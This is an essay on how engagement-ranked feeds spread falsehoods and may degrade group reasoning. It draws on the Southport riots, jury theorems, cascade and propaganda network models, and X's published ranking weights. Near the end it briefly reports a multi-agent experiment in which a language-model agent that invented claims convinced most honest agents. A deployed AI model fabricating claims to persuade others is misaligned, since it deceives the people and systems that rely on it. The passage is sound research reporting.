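# Persuasive Falsehoods Online: Whether Amplification Undermines Collective Reasoning, and What Could Counter It

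## The argument and the terms it uses

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention of the person spreading them; disinformation is the deliberate kind. Both are far older than the internet, but social media changed how they spread. Platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok decide what to show each user largely by predicting what that user will react to, so a claim can pass from an obscure account to millions of people in an afternoon, before anyone has checked it. Many researchers, legislators and journalists think this harms collective reasoning, the process by which a group gathers, shares and weighs evidence to reach common conclusions. Others think the concern is exaggerated. The two sides often fail to address each other's points, because the case against online feeds is a chain of claims, and people regularly offer evidence for one as though it established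 the rest.

### Southport, July 2024

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, a seventeen-year-old born in Cardiff, killed three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The law barred police and press from naming a suspect of that age. *From rumours to riots* (2024), a dispatch from ISD, a research institute that tracks extremism, traces what happened next. Within hours an X user falsely named the attacker as "Ali al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before and was on an "MI6 watch list". A small site called Channel3 Now put the name into an article, and accounts with large followings, one of them 2.8 million, cited the article. Around midday on 30 July the police announced that the name was false. By three that afternoon more than 18,000 accounts had mentioned it on X, over 30,000 times in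 all. That evening rioters attacked the town's mosque, and in the following days violent disorder broke out in towns and cities across the UK.

Probably few of the people who saw the name followed the account that invented it. It reached them through amplification, the extra reach a post gets from ranking, recommendation and resharing, beyond the people who chose to follow its author. Users did much of the resharing, but the platforms' own software also spread the name. X listed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested the query "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" to people who searched for the town, in one case about nine hours after the police denial. A witness from a migrants' charity later urged the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), not to blame X alone, since nobody would blame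 a carrier pigeon for its message. He had a point about the wider causes of the violence, but his comparison leaves out the extra reach that platforms give to the posts that excite people most.

Engagement means the recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, reposts, replies and viewing time. Persuasiveness is a message's power to change what people believe. The invented name drew enormous engagement, but that alone does not show how many people it persuaded.

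The meaning of "misinformation" varies. The committee first defines it as verifiably false information shared without intent to mislead, but then treats disinformation as a sub-category of it, which makes sense only if misinformation also includes falsehoods meant to mislead. The broader sense is more useful here because many people who repeated the name probably believed it, some may not have, and their readers saw the same words either way.

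### What editors filtered, and what they let through

Until the 2000s, anyone who wanted a mass audience needed a newspaper, a publisher or a broadcaster, and the people who ran these decided what went out. In *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris contrasts older media, which carried messages from the few to the many, with social media, which lets ordinary people broadcast to large audiences. An editor who received the Southport post would have had to consider the law on naming minors, and might have noticed that MI5, not MI6, handles domestic terrorism. The editor would probably not have published the story. But restraint also had a drawback. Another Commons committee concluded that the shortage of official information had left room for misinformation to grow.

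The gatekeepers' record was mixed. In April 1989 *The Sun*, then Britain's best-selling daily, printed false allegations under the headline "The Truth" that Liverpool supporters had robbed the dying in the Hillsborough stadium disaster. Ranking software played no part in spreading them. Gatekeepers also kept out much that was true, and Harris credits social media with spreading evidence of police misconduct that shaped later protest movements.

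The political scientist L. Jason Anastasopoulos, writing in the Journal of Democracy (2026), grants most of this. He agrees that academic publishing is slow and exclusionary and that editorial boards were insular. But he argues that they also sorted ideas in a way that bore "some relationship to whether an idea was sound", while what replaced them sorts by engagement. He contrasts the obscurity of the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom with the fame of Malcolm Gladwell, which is a weak example because popular writers outsold scholars long before social media. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which humans could supposedly only watch, is a better one. In January 2026 its agents seemed to be founding religions and writing manifestos against humanity. Well-known technology figures publicly marvelled at it, and a cryptocurrency token linked to the site rose 1,800 percent in 24 hours. Security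 researchers then found that 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents. This came out within days, but it reached only a fraction of the audience, and people had already spent their money.

The new arrangement has benefits as well as problems. In *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, Alfano and Klein (2019) list what the internet increased: the volume and speed of information, the amount of accurate information, the variety of sources, and the power of ordinary people to make themselves heard. Each looks like a gain, but the combination causes trouble because more sources arriving faster leave people less time to tell the good ones from the bad. People also did not become equally audible. Information in online networks flows through hubs, a small number of very well-connected people who have something like an editor's power over what others hear without an editor's obligations.

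### The hope that truth wins

The case for leaving speech alone has long relied on the prediction that true claims will tend to win if all claims can compete. John Milton made this prediction in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against a law that required printers to get a licence before publishing. He did not extend the freedom to publish to Catholics. He thought truth does not lose "in a free and open encounter", which means that truth and falsehood have to meet in front of the same readers, without the state holding either back.

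John Stuart Mill claimed less for truth than people tend to remember. *On Liberty* (1859) calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. Mill thought truth's real advantage was that later generations would rediscover a true opinion however often it was suppressed, though he expected this to happen over centuries. His argument also depends on people hearing opposing views from those who believe them. And he made an exception that closely fits Southport. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. A social media feed shows the same post to the reader at home and the man already outside the mosque.

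American judges turned the hope into legal doctrine. Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), wrote of "free trade in ideas" and said the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in the market. William O. Douglas used the phrase "market place of ideas" in a 1953 opinion. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

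For the marketplace metaphor to hold as economics, buyers must be able to inspect the goods and must suffer for a bad purchase. Someone who believes a false story about a stranger usually suffers nothing. Sellers may not suffer either. ISD observed that some of the "breaking news" accounts that spread the Southport rumours earn money on X and appear to face no consequences for getting facts wrong. Louis Brandeis added another condition in 1927, writing that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time". In Southport, the riot took place in the evening, after a correction at midday.

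### Four premises

The argument that amplification undermines collective reasoning says, in effect, that online feeds fail these conditions badly enough to matter. It runs as follows.

1. Online reach follows reactions, not support. How many people see a claim depends on the engagement it draws, and only incidentally on the evidence for it.
2. What persuades is not reliably what is best supported.
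3. Readers are moved by what they meet. Seeing a claim changes what at least some of them believe.
4. The effect is large enough to make groups reach worse conclusions than they otherwise would.

The claim about reach is only that nothing in how content is distributed holds falsehoods back, not that they travel further than truths. It would be wrong if people reacted more strongly to well-supported claims, since engagement would then be a rough guide to evidence. It would also matter much less if most people who see false claims follow the accounts that post them or go looking for them, so that ranking adds few readers.

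A truth advantage would be evidence against the claim about persuasion. The term means the degree to which arguing for a true claim persuades better than arguing for a false one, other things being equal. Researchers can test for it by assigning equally skilled persuaders true or false positions and comparing how well they persuade. If those defending true positions did much better, Milton would be partly right even about a feed ranked by engagement, as long as both sides reached the same readers.

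Exposure might also change very little. Readers may discount what they see from strangers, or they may have agreed already. ISD found that the four most widely shared X posts containing the false name came from accounts that frequently promote anti-Muslim and anti-migrant narratives, and much of their audience presumably agreed already. An experiment that randomly assigned people to see a false claim and found their beliefs unchanged would be evidence against the third premise. A correlation between seeing a claim and believing it would not support the premise, because the people who saw the claim may have believed it beforehand.

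The argument depends most on the claim about size, which is also the hardest to test, partly because it needs a baseline. How much worse things are depends on whether the comparison is with a feed in order of posting, the newspapers of 1989 or no news at all. The premise fails if false beliefs stay confined to a few people, if individual errors cancel when a group pools its judgements (formal accounts of group accuracy specify when they do), or if courts, laboratories and the press catch the errors before anyone relies on them. Harris reports that several scholars regard the worry as a "moral panic", pointing to data in which a small minority of users consume and share most of the misinformation. He replies that such studies tend to count only content from consistently unreliable publishers and to concentrate on Western countries, and that a small number of deceived voters can decide a close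 election. His point about counting is a good one, since the Southport name began with an individual X user who might well have been missed by a list of outlets or accounts that repeatedly publish misinformation. These replies show that the effect could be larger than the measurements suggest, but not that it is.

Harris also thinks that misinformation does more than create false beliefs. It can reduce trust in accurate sources and distort people's sense of what the evidence is. His example of lost trust is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who stayed at his post on a Philippine island for about thirty years after 1944. Search parties left him newspapers and family photographs, which he took for enemy fakes. When his brother called to him over a loudspeaker, he thought it was a skilled impersonation. Onoda's training had taught him to expect forgery, and Harris fears that constant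 talk of fake news, including talk that exaggerates the problem, could do the same to ordinary readers. A group whose members believe nothing they read will also reach bad conclusions, so "moved" in the third premise has to cover trust as well as belief.

### Posted, seen, believed, acted on

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating four different events as one: someone posts a claim, many people see it, some believe it, and a few act on it. There are figures for each event in the Southport case, and a figure for one does not measure another.

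The committee's figure of 420,000 views of the false name across social media is almost certainly a count of posts. A single reply containing the name had 1.4 million views by 8 August, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The committee's other figure for the name, a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, is the sum of the followers of every account and page where it appeared. That is about 25 times the population of the UK, and it includes followers who never opened the app. The best figure for what people saw is 155 million impressions on X, between 29 July and 9 August, for false or unfounded claims about the attacker. An impression means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for dozens in an evening.

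Measuring belief requires a survey. The Skeptic's *The Southport attack wasn't ideologically motivated; the misinformation around it is* compares two YouGov polls. In August 2024, just after the claims had spread, 11% of respondents thought Rudakubana was a Muslim and 4% thought religious terrorism was his motive. By January 2025 the figures were 24% and 23%, although the evidence against both beliefs had grown. The Skeptic interprets this as evidence that the rumours outlasted the fact checks. That may be right, but prosecutors charged him in October 2024 with possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, and some respondents may have drawn a mistaken conclusion from accurate news.

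The accounts disagree about how far online falsehoods led people to act. *When lies go viral* (Munk and Ahmad, 2026) describes a loop in which online falsehoods sparked violence and people then recirculated them to justify it, but it draws on forty secondary sources and so relies on their assumptions. The police inspectorate's report, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* (HMICFRS), is more guarded. It calls the causes "complex" and says the speed and volume of online content helped the disorder to spread. The Children's Commissioner's *Children's involvement in the 2024 riots* rejects the popular explanation that misinformation drove the children whom police had charged, though it concludes that misinformation played a role. The children talked about curiosity, the thrill of the moment and grudges against the police.

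Those interviews covered 14 children, according to YJLC's *The Involvement of Children in the 2024 UK Riots*, and people are not always good judges of their own motives. A boy who wandered over to see what was happening still joined a crowd that organisers had used the false story to gather, so misinformation can contribute to a riot even if most participants never believed it. However, the worst of the rioting came after a judge allowed the press to publish Rudakubana's real name on 1 August. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile this evidence, in which long-running false claims build up a sense of threat and a particular event or rumour then sets it off.

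Sometimes the whole chain is visible in one person. In December 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch went armed to a Washington pizzeria because online videos and posts had convinced him that politicians were trafficking children there. His text messages and a recording for his children, which Harris quotes, leave little doubt that he believed it, though such documentation is rare.

The four events need not happen together, as when people share a false post mainly to mock it. Thousands repost it with a joke attached, and each repost brings it more viewers, because a system that counts replies and reposts may not distinguish scorn from agreement. Yet hardly any of the sharers believe the post, and nobody acts on it. This case fits the premise that reach follows reactions but doesn't support the premise that readers are persuaded. The sharers amplify misinformation without misinforming their own readers,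 since they repeat the claim in order to deny it.

Something similar happened during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, when a false story blaming the fires on arson spread on Twitter under its own hashtag. In *#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"*, Weber, Nasim and colleagues (2020) found two communities in the discussion, one that pushed the arson story and another that retweeted more and linked to mainstream reports debunking it. Anyone who measured belief by counting uses of the hashtag would have counted the debunkers as believers.

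Ridicule is not always harmless, though. Alfano and Klein report the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that a speaker's intention can get lost as a message spreads through a network, so that later readers take a joke as testimony. One of Moltbook's most viral posts, a manifesto announcing the end of the "age of humans", came from a man who thought it would be funny to pose as a language model. The harm a mocked claim does depends on how many people receive it without the mockery, which share counts don't measure.

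## What makes a group reason well or badly

The fourth premise, that amplification leads groups to worse conclusions, needs a standard for "worse". The most useful one is accuracy. A group reasons well to the extent that its way of handling evidence leads it to true conclusions across the questions it faces.

This only makes sense for questions whose right answer does not depend on what the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls decisions on such questions "correctness-apt". One such question is who attacked the children in Southport. How many asylum seekers Britain should admit is partly a matter of values, so two people can disagree about it without either believing anything false.

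### Accuracy and what people mistake for it

A group can reach the truth by luck, so one true conclusion is weak evidence that it reasons well. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, simulated communities of ten scientists choosing between treatments of unknown quality. The scientists wanted to pick the best treatment, but they also wanted to do what their colleagues did. When the wish to conform was strong, the community settled on the best of three treatments 34% of the time, the best of four 25% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Without that wish, it found the best of five more than 88% of the time. Even when a conformist community chooses correctly, nobody should trust it with the next question. A careful group can also get one case wrong because its evidence happens to be misleading. The definition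 of good group reasoning therefore has to concern a group's record over many cases.

Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a group reasons. In the same simulations, with only two treatments to choose from, groups whose members had almost no wish to conform adopted the better one 96% of the time, compared with 55% when that wish was stronger. When it was stronger still, all members acted alike in 99% of runs but held the same belief in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to Charles Maitland, physician to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu. He had overseen her son's inoculation against smallpox in Turkey and knew that it worked, yet he was reluctant to perform it in front of his English colleagues. In some runs, a whole subgroup learned which treatment was better but kept using the worse one because each member was matching the others.

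Low polarisation is no better as a measure. Chemists who all believe that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston are not polarised, but they are wrong. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) modelled the dispute between this theory and the oxygen theory that replaced it. It separately measured which theory the simulated chemists favoured, how far apart their numerical predictions were, and how accurate those predictions were. Half the chemists could observe only how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other half could observe only how its weight changed. When the two halves exchanged predictions but not their confidence in each theory, they ended up favouring different theories. But a gap between two groups' predictions does not by itself show that they disagree about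 theory, because the two halves' predictions also differed in a comparison run where the chemists had no rival theories to choose between.

The definition is harder to apply when the public is wrong but its experts are right. It seems odd to say either that such a society has reasoned well or that it has reasoned badly. The answer depends on which group is meant. The experts reasoned well about the question they studied, but the society as a whole did not if the people who had to act on the answer, such as voters, ministers and family doctors, never came to believe it. If a country's cancer specialists know that smoking kills but its legislators do not, it will pass the same laws as a country where nobody knows.

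### Many independent votes

Groups can also be far more accurate than their members. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

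If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time, even if no one in the group knows much. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely most of them are to come up wrong.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote makes errors more likely when each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If 101 voters each have a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 66% of the time. At 48% each, that falls to about 34%, and adding voters lowers it further. A campaign that reduced everyone's accuracy by four percentage points could therefore do a lot of damage to a group near 50%, though on most public questions nobody knows how near the voters are.

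Independence is the condition that fails most often. Suppose all 101 voters copy the same false post in 30% of cases and judge for themselves, as before, in the rest. The majority is wrong whenever they copy the post and right 98% of the time otherwise, so its overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 69%. Even a million voters would be right no more than 70% of the time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of a more realistic version of the theorem, the group "cannot beat the facts" that its members share. Voting in secret doesn't help either, because voters who have never met will make the same mistakes if they read the same misleading report.

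How the copying is distributed also matters. Suppose instead that on every question each voter has a separate 30% chance of copying a false post. An individual is still right 42% of the time, but the majority of 101 is now right only about 5% of the time. This is because copying now affects every question and tips nearly every vote, whereas before it affected only 30% of questions. A survey that measured only how often individuals are right would give the same result for both societies.

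### How sensible people end up copying

Economists showed in the early 1990s that perfectly rational people, not just gullible ones, can all copy one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. An information cascade occurs when someone's best option is to make the same choice whatever their own private evidence suggests.

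In their example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each has a private hint that is correct, say, 60% of the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Ann goes first and follows her hint, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does as she did. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt, but Carol's hint is unfavourable. She knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these slightly outweigh her own, so she puts the chance that adopting is right at about 53% and adopts. She would also have adopted with a favourable hint, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him.

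With hints that are 60% accurate, a cascade has begun by the time the third person chooses about three times in four. If p is the accuracy of each hint, the probability that a cascade is correct is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is 63% at p = 0.6. A majority vote by the same 101 people, held in secret, would be right 98% of the time. The cascade does worse because the crowd's behaviour comes to depend on only the first few of its 101 hints.

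If people could see one another's hints as well as their choices, they would eventually settle on the right answer. They can go wrong when they see what others did but not why. A count of likes or reposts gives them only the choices. Patients on a transplant waiting list likewise know that earlier patients refused a kidney but not why, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that they refuse good kidneys as a result. Well-informed people who choose early can make matters worse. If Ann chooses first and everyone knows that her hint is slightly better than theirs, Bob and everyone after him will copy her, and the whole crowd will rely on one person. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this risk.

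Cascades should be easy to break, because the people in them know how little evidence the cascade rests on. A single public announcement can be enough, even if it is no more reliable than a private hint. This fragility is more typical of fads than of some political rumours. The false belief that the Southport attacker was a Muslim became more common even as the evidence against it grew. A pure cascade would probably have collapsed, so something else must have sustained that belief. The model also assumes that people face coarse choices, such as adopting or rejecting something. When people can express degrees of confidence, their choices usually continue to reveal something about their evidence.

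### Learning from neighbours

In a cascade each person chooses once and never finds out how the choice turned out. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, studied people who choose repeatedly, see the results and share them. Philosophers have since used a simple version of their model to represent communities of scientists. It runs like this:

1. There are two options, for instance two treatments. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and nobody knows which. In fact it is 60%.
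2. Each scientist starts with a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that gives their estimate of the probability that B is the better option.
3. Those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, say ten. The others use A and so find out nothing new about B.
4. Everyone looks at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and revises their credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.
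5. They repeat this until every credence is above 0.99, or until every credence is below 0.5. In that second case nobody tries B again, and the mistake becomes permanent.

The update formula in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (Michalski, Serwata and colleagues, 2022) is simple enough to work out by hand if credences are turned into odds. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Each success of B multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

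A reader who starts with a credence of 0.5 that B is better hears of two ten-trial studies, one with four successes and one with eight. The total is twelve successes and eight failures, a surplus of four successes, so the odds rise to 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, and the credence to about 0.84. A second reader, who starts at the same credence but hears only of the first study, has a surplus of two failures, so the odds fall to 1 / 1.5² and the credence to about 0.31. Both readers have calculated correctly from true reports, but the first now thinks B is very probably better and the second thinks it is probably worse.

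Bala and Goyal proved that more communication can make a society less accurate. They imagined an infinite line of people, each of whom sees the results of the person on either side. Everyone starts out moderately in favour of B, which is the better option, and tries it once per round. This society is certain to settle on B eventually. Then they added a "Royal Family" of five people whose results everyone sees. If all five fail in the first round, each onlooker sees five failures and at most three local successes. Everyone gives up B, and no further evidence about it ever appears. With a success rate of 60%, the chance of this happening in the first round is only about 1%, but the error would be permanent and would spread across an infinite population, most of whom had good results. The highly connected hubs that Alfano and Klein describe in online networks are in a similar position to the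 Royal Family.

### True results, false conclusions

Selective sharing is the practice of misleading people by passing on only the true results that favour one side. In December 1953, for example, the heads of six American tobacco companies met to discuss research linking cigarettes to cancer and decided to counter it with research of their own choosing. The committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised findings favourable to smoking. Much of the research in the pamphlet came from independent scientists who had done nothing wrong.

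Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added policy makers and a propagandist to the Bala-Goyal model. The policy makers update their credences but run no trials. Each listens to a certain number of scientists and starts out doubtful about option B. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, each round, passes on to the policy makers only those that favour option A. He invents nothing and has no contact with the scientists. For a wide range of settings, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

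The propagandist depends on random variation in small studies. Even if B succeeds 60% of the time, about one in six ten-trial studies will show four or fewer successes. If twenty scientists are testing B, he can expect three or four such results every round.

Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers who heard more scientists were harder to deceive, at every setting they tried. A rough calculation with the numbers above shows why. Each scientist a policy maker listens to reports, on average, two more successes than failures per round, while the results the propagandist selects from all twenty contain about 9.4 more failures than successes. A policy maker who hears four scientists therefore receives 8 surplus successes against 9.4 surplus failures and drifts towards the false belief, while one who hears five drifts slowly towards the truth. On a harder question, where B succeeds either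 55% or 45% of the time, the policy maker would need to hear sixteen of the twenty to drift towards the truth.

More research does not necessarily help. If the number of scientists doubles to forty and the policy maker still hears from only five, the propagandist has twice as many results to choose from, while the policy maker hears no more than before. Larger studies do help, because they go wrong less often. Weatherall and colleagues gave the scientific community a fixed total of 100 trials a round and found that policy makers did better when a few scientists ran large studies than when many ran small ones. Slow deliberation can save scientists from a hasty mistake, but it may leave the public worse off when the propagandist has the advantage, because every extra round of debate gives him more material.

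The model seems to favour the propagandist unfairly, because a policy maker who hears about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repeating a finding does increase its influence. In the worked example, a reader who sees the weaker study four times and the stronger one once, and counts each encounter as new evidence, ends up at 0.31, just as if the stronger study did not exist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective, but the pattern was much the same.

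A propagandist could also pay for studies and publish only the ones he likes. This works best if the studies are tiny. With money for a thousand trials, he could run a thousand studies of one trial each and report only the 400 or so failures. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that this is often less effective than sharing other people's work, and it is certainly more expensive. The results he shares don't have to be unrepresentative. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. He was right, and his work helped the industry by drawing attention to causes of cancer other than cigarettes.

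Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, policy makers get all their information from a reporter who, for the sake of fairness, gives them one result on each side every round. They still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the reporter picked two results at random, and never faster. A random selection limits how much evidence people see but doesn't push them towards either side. An online feed that shows people a small part of the available evidence will slow them down, but it will mislead them as the propagandist does only if it favours one side, as it would if the results that drew the most reactions also tended to be wrong.

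In these models a group can go wrong without anyone making a false statement or being irrational, but different evidence supports each part of that claim. The propagandist model shows that false statements are unnecessary, but its policy makers are rational only in a limited sense, because they treat the evidence they receive as though no one had selected it. If the reader who saw only the four-success study knew that there had been two studies, and that the sender hides any with five or more successes, she could infer that the missing study was probably favourable. Her credence would then be about 0.50 instead of 0.31. Few readers know that much about the evidence they have not been shown. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could adjust for filtering, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources lead to permanent polarisation.

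Cascades support the claim about rationality better than Bala and Goyal's model does, since Carol and Dan understand their situation completely and reason without error. Bala and Goyal's agents learn from their neighbours' results but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices, and they never try an option just to learn about it. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a Royal Family can also prevent learning among fully strategic agents, so that failure doesn't depend on these simplifications.

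This makes the problem hard to solve by fact-checking, because a checker who compared each of the propagandist's reports with the original study would have to pass them all.

### What a model can establish

These models show that a group can fail to reach the right answer even if every statement in circulation is true and everyone thinks clearly. Many people assume otherwise, but a single consistent counterexample refutes that assumption, and the models supply several. They also show that some changes, such as hearing from more scientists or running larger studies, should help under stated conditions.

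Such models can't show how often these failures happen or how much harm they do. Weatherall and colleagues claim a little more than bare possibility for their model. They call it "how-potentially", meaning that it is realistic enough to describe something that could really occur, and they combine it with the historical record of what the tobacco companies did. For tobacco this is persuasive, because internal documents show that the companies adopted the strategy deliberately. But many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians, so the model can't be used to determine how much of the delay in regulation was due to selective sharing. Applying it to a social media feed would require facts that a simulation can't provide, including how many independent sources a typical user hears from and which side of a question the ranking tends to favour.

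A model's results can also depend on arbitrary settings. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that scientists in the Bala-Goyal model were sometimes more reliable as a group when they knew less about one another's results, though they took longer to agree. If everyone sees the better option do badly early on by chance, they may all abandon it, whereas in a sparser network somebody keeps testing it. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of knowing less was not robust. They advise against reducing contact between scientists. Weatherall and colleagues, summarising that work, say the benefit appears only when the problem is hard.

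People may also behave differently from simulated agents. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts how Lazer and Friedman's simulations predicted that less connected groups would do better on complex problems, but Mason and Watts found the opposite with human participants. Unlike the simulated agents, real people copied only part of what their neighbours were doing.

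Researchers can now run such experiments on groups of language models, which can respond to written arguments as well as numbers. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a single agent that made up claims convinced most of nine honest agents, although it had more difficulty convincing them of implausible claims. Because that agent was lying, the experiment does not show how well language models would cope with a propagandist who made only true statements.

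## How a ranked feed decides what spreads

Whether a feed misleads a group or only slows it down depends on how the feed selects what people see. Most platforms keep the details secret, but Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and newer versions in 2026. Anyone can therefore check, at least for X, the premise that a claim's reach online depends on the reactions it gets and only incidentally on the evidence for it.

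### One score per post

X's main feed, "For You", uses engagement-based ranking, which means that it orders posts by the reactions a model expects each of them to draw. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out how the 2023 version worked. Each time a user opened the feed, the system collected roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A simple model discarded the least promising. A neural network then took several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement, and estimated how likely this user was to reply, repost, like, click on the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. Finally, the system combined these estimates into a score:

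S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, w is the weight X gives to that reaction, and Σ means adding up the products. The posts with the highest scores went to the top.

The probabilities are forecasts, and a better model would make them more accurate. X chooses the weights, which set how much each reaction counts. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

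Suppose the system has to order two posts for one reader. It predicts that she will reply to post A with probability 0.01, repost it with probability 0.03 and like it with probability 0.10. For post B the figures are 0.002, 0.08 and 0.25. Leaving out the other reactions, the scores are:

- A: 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.215
- B: 13.5 × 0.002 + 1.0 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.232

B comes first, although she is five times as likely to reply to A. B would come first whether it was true or false, because the sum has no term for evidence. A false claim loses reach under this formula only if people react to it less.

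### What X changed in 2026

X released the code of a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*, describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that now predicts reactions without any hand-engineered features. As before, the last step is a weighted combination of the predicted reactions.

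In August X added the weights it was actually using. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed the main ones, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) listed more.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 |
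| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights for reposts and likes are the same as in 2023, but the weight for replies has fallen from 13.5 to 5. If nothing else changed, post A's score would drop to 0.130 and post B's to 0.215, so B's narrow lead would become a wide one.

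The negative weights do less to stop a bad post than their size suggests, because each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes. For a viewer with a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.02.

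Because the predictions are personal, a negative reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person who reacted. This protects authors from organised campaigns of false reports. But when sceptical readers reject a false claim, its rank falls mainly for other sceptical readers, and the people most inclined to believe it may still see it near the top.

After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which limits amplification a little. But it also moves some little-seen posts by small accounts up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, to test them with strangers. Separate filters hide posts that X has labelled as spam, hate speech, impersonation or breaches of its civic integrity rules, among other things. Antipov's list of these labels includes no general label for false claims.

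The new formula also counts predicted viewing time. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of this prediction, arguing that people pause over "trashy content" they would never choose to repost. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's unsigned reading of the August code, found a weight of 0.004 for each second that X expects someone to spend on a post, so two minutes of expected viewing count about as much as a like predicted with certainty.

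Any list of weights goes out of date quickly. In 2023 CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the figure in a later version of the same file. In the post *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by about the end of November 2026. But X has kept the weighted sum through all these revisions.

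### Whether false news travels further

Li and Gao take a 2018 finding for granted in their paper's title. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced how about 126,000 stories investigated by fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread faster than true ones, reached more people and passed through longer chains of reposts. People were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one.

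This evidence is about users more than ranking, since Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016. It is also limited to contested stories that fact-checkers thought worth examining, a small and unusual part of the news.

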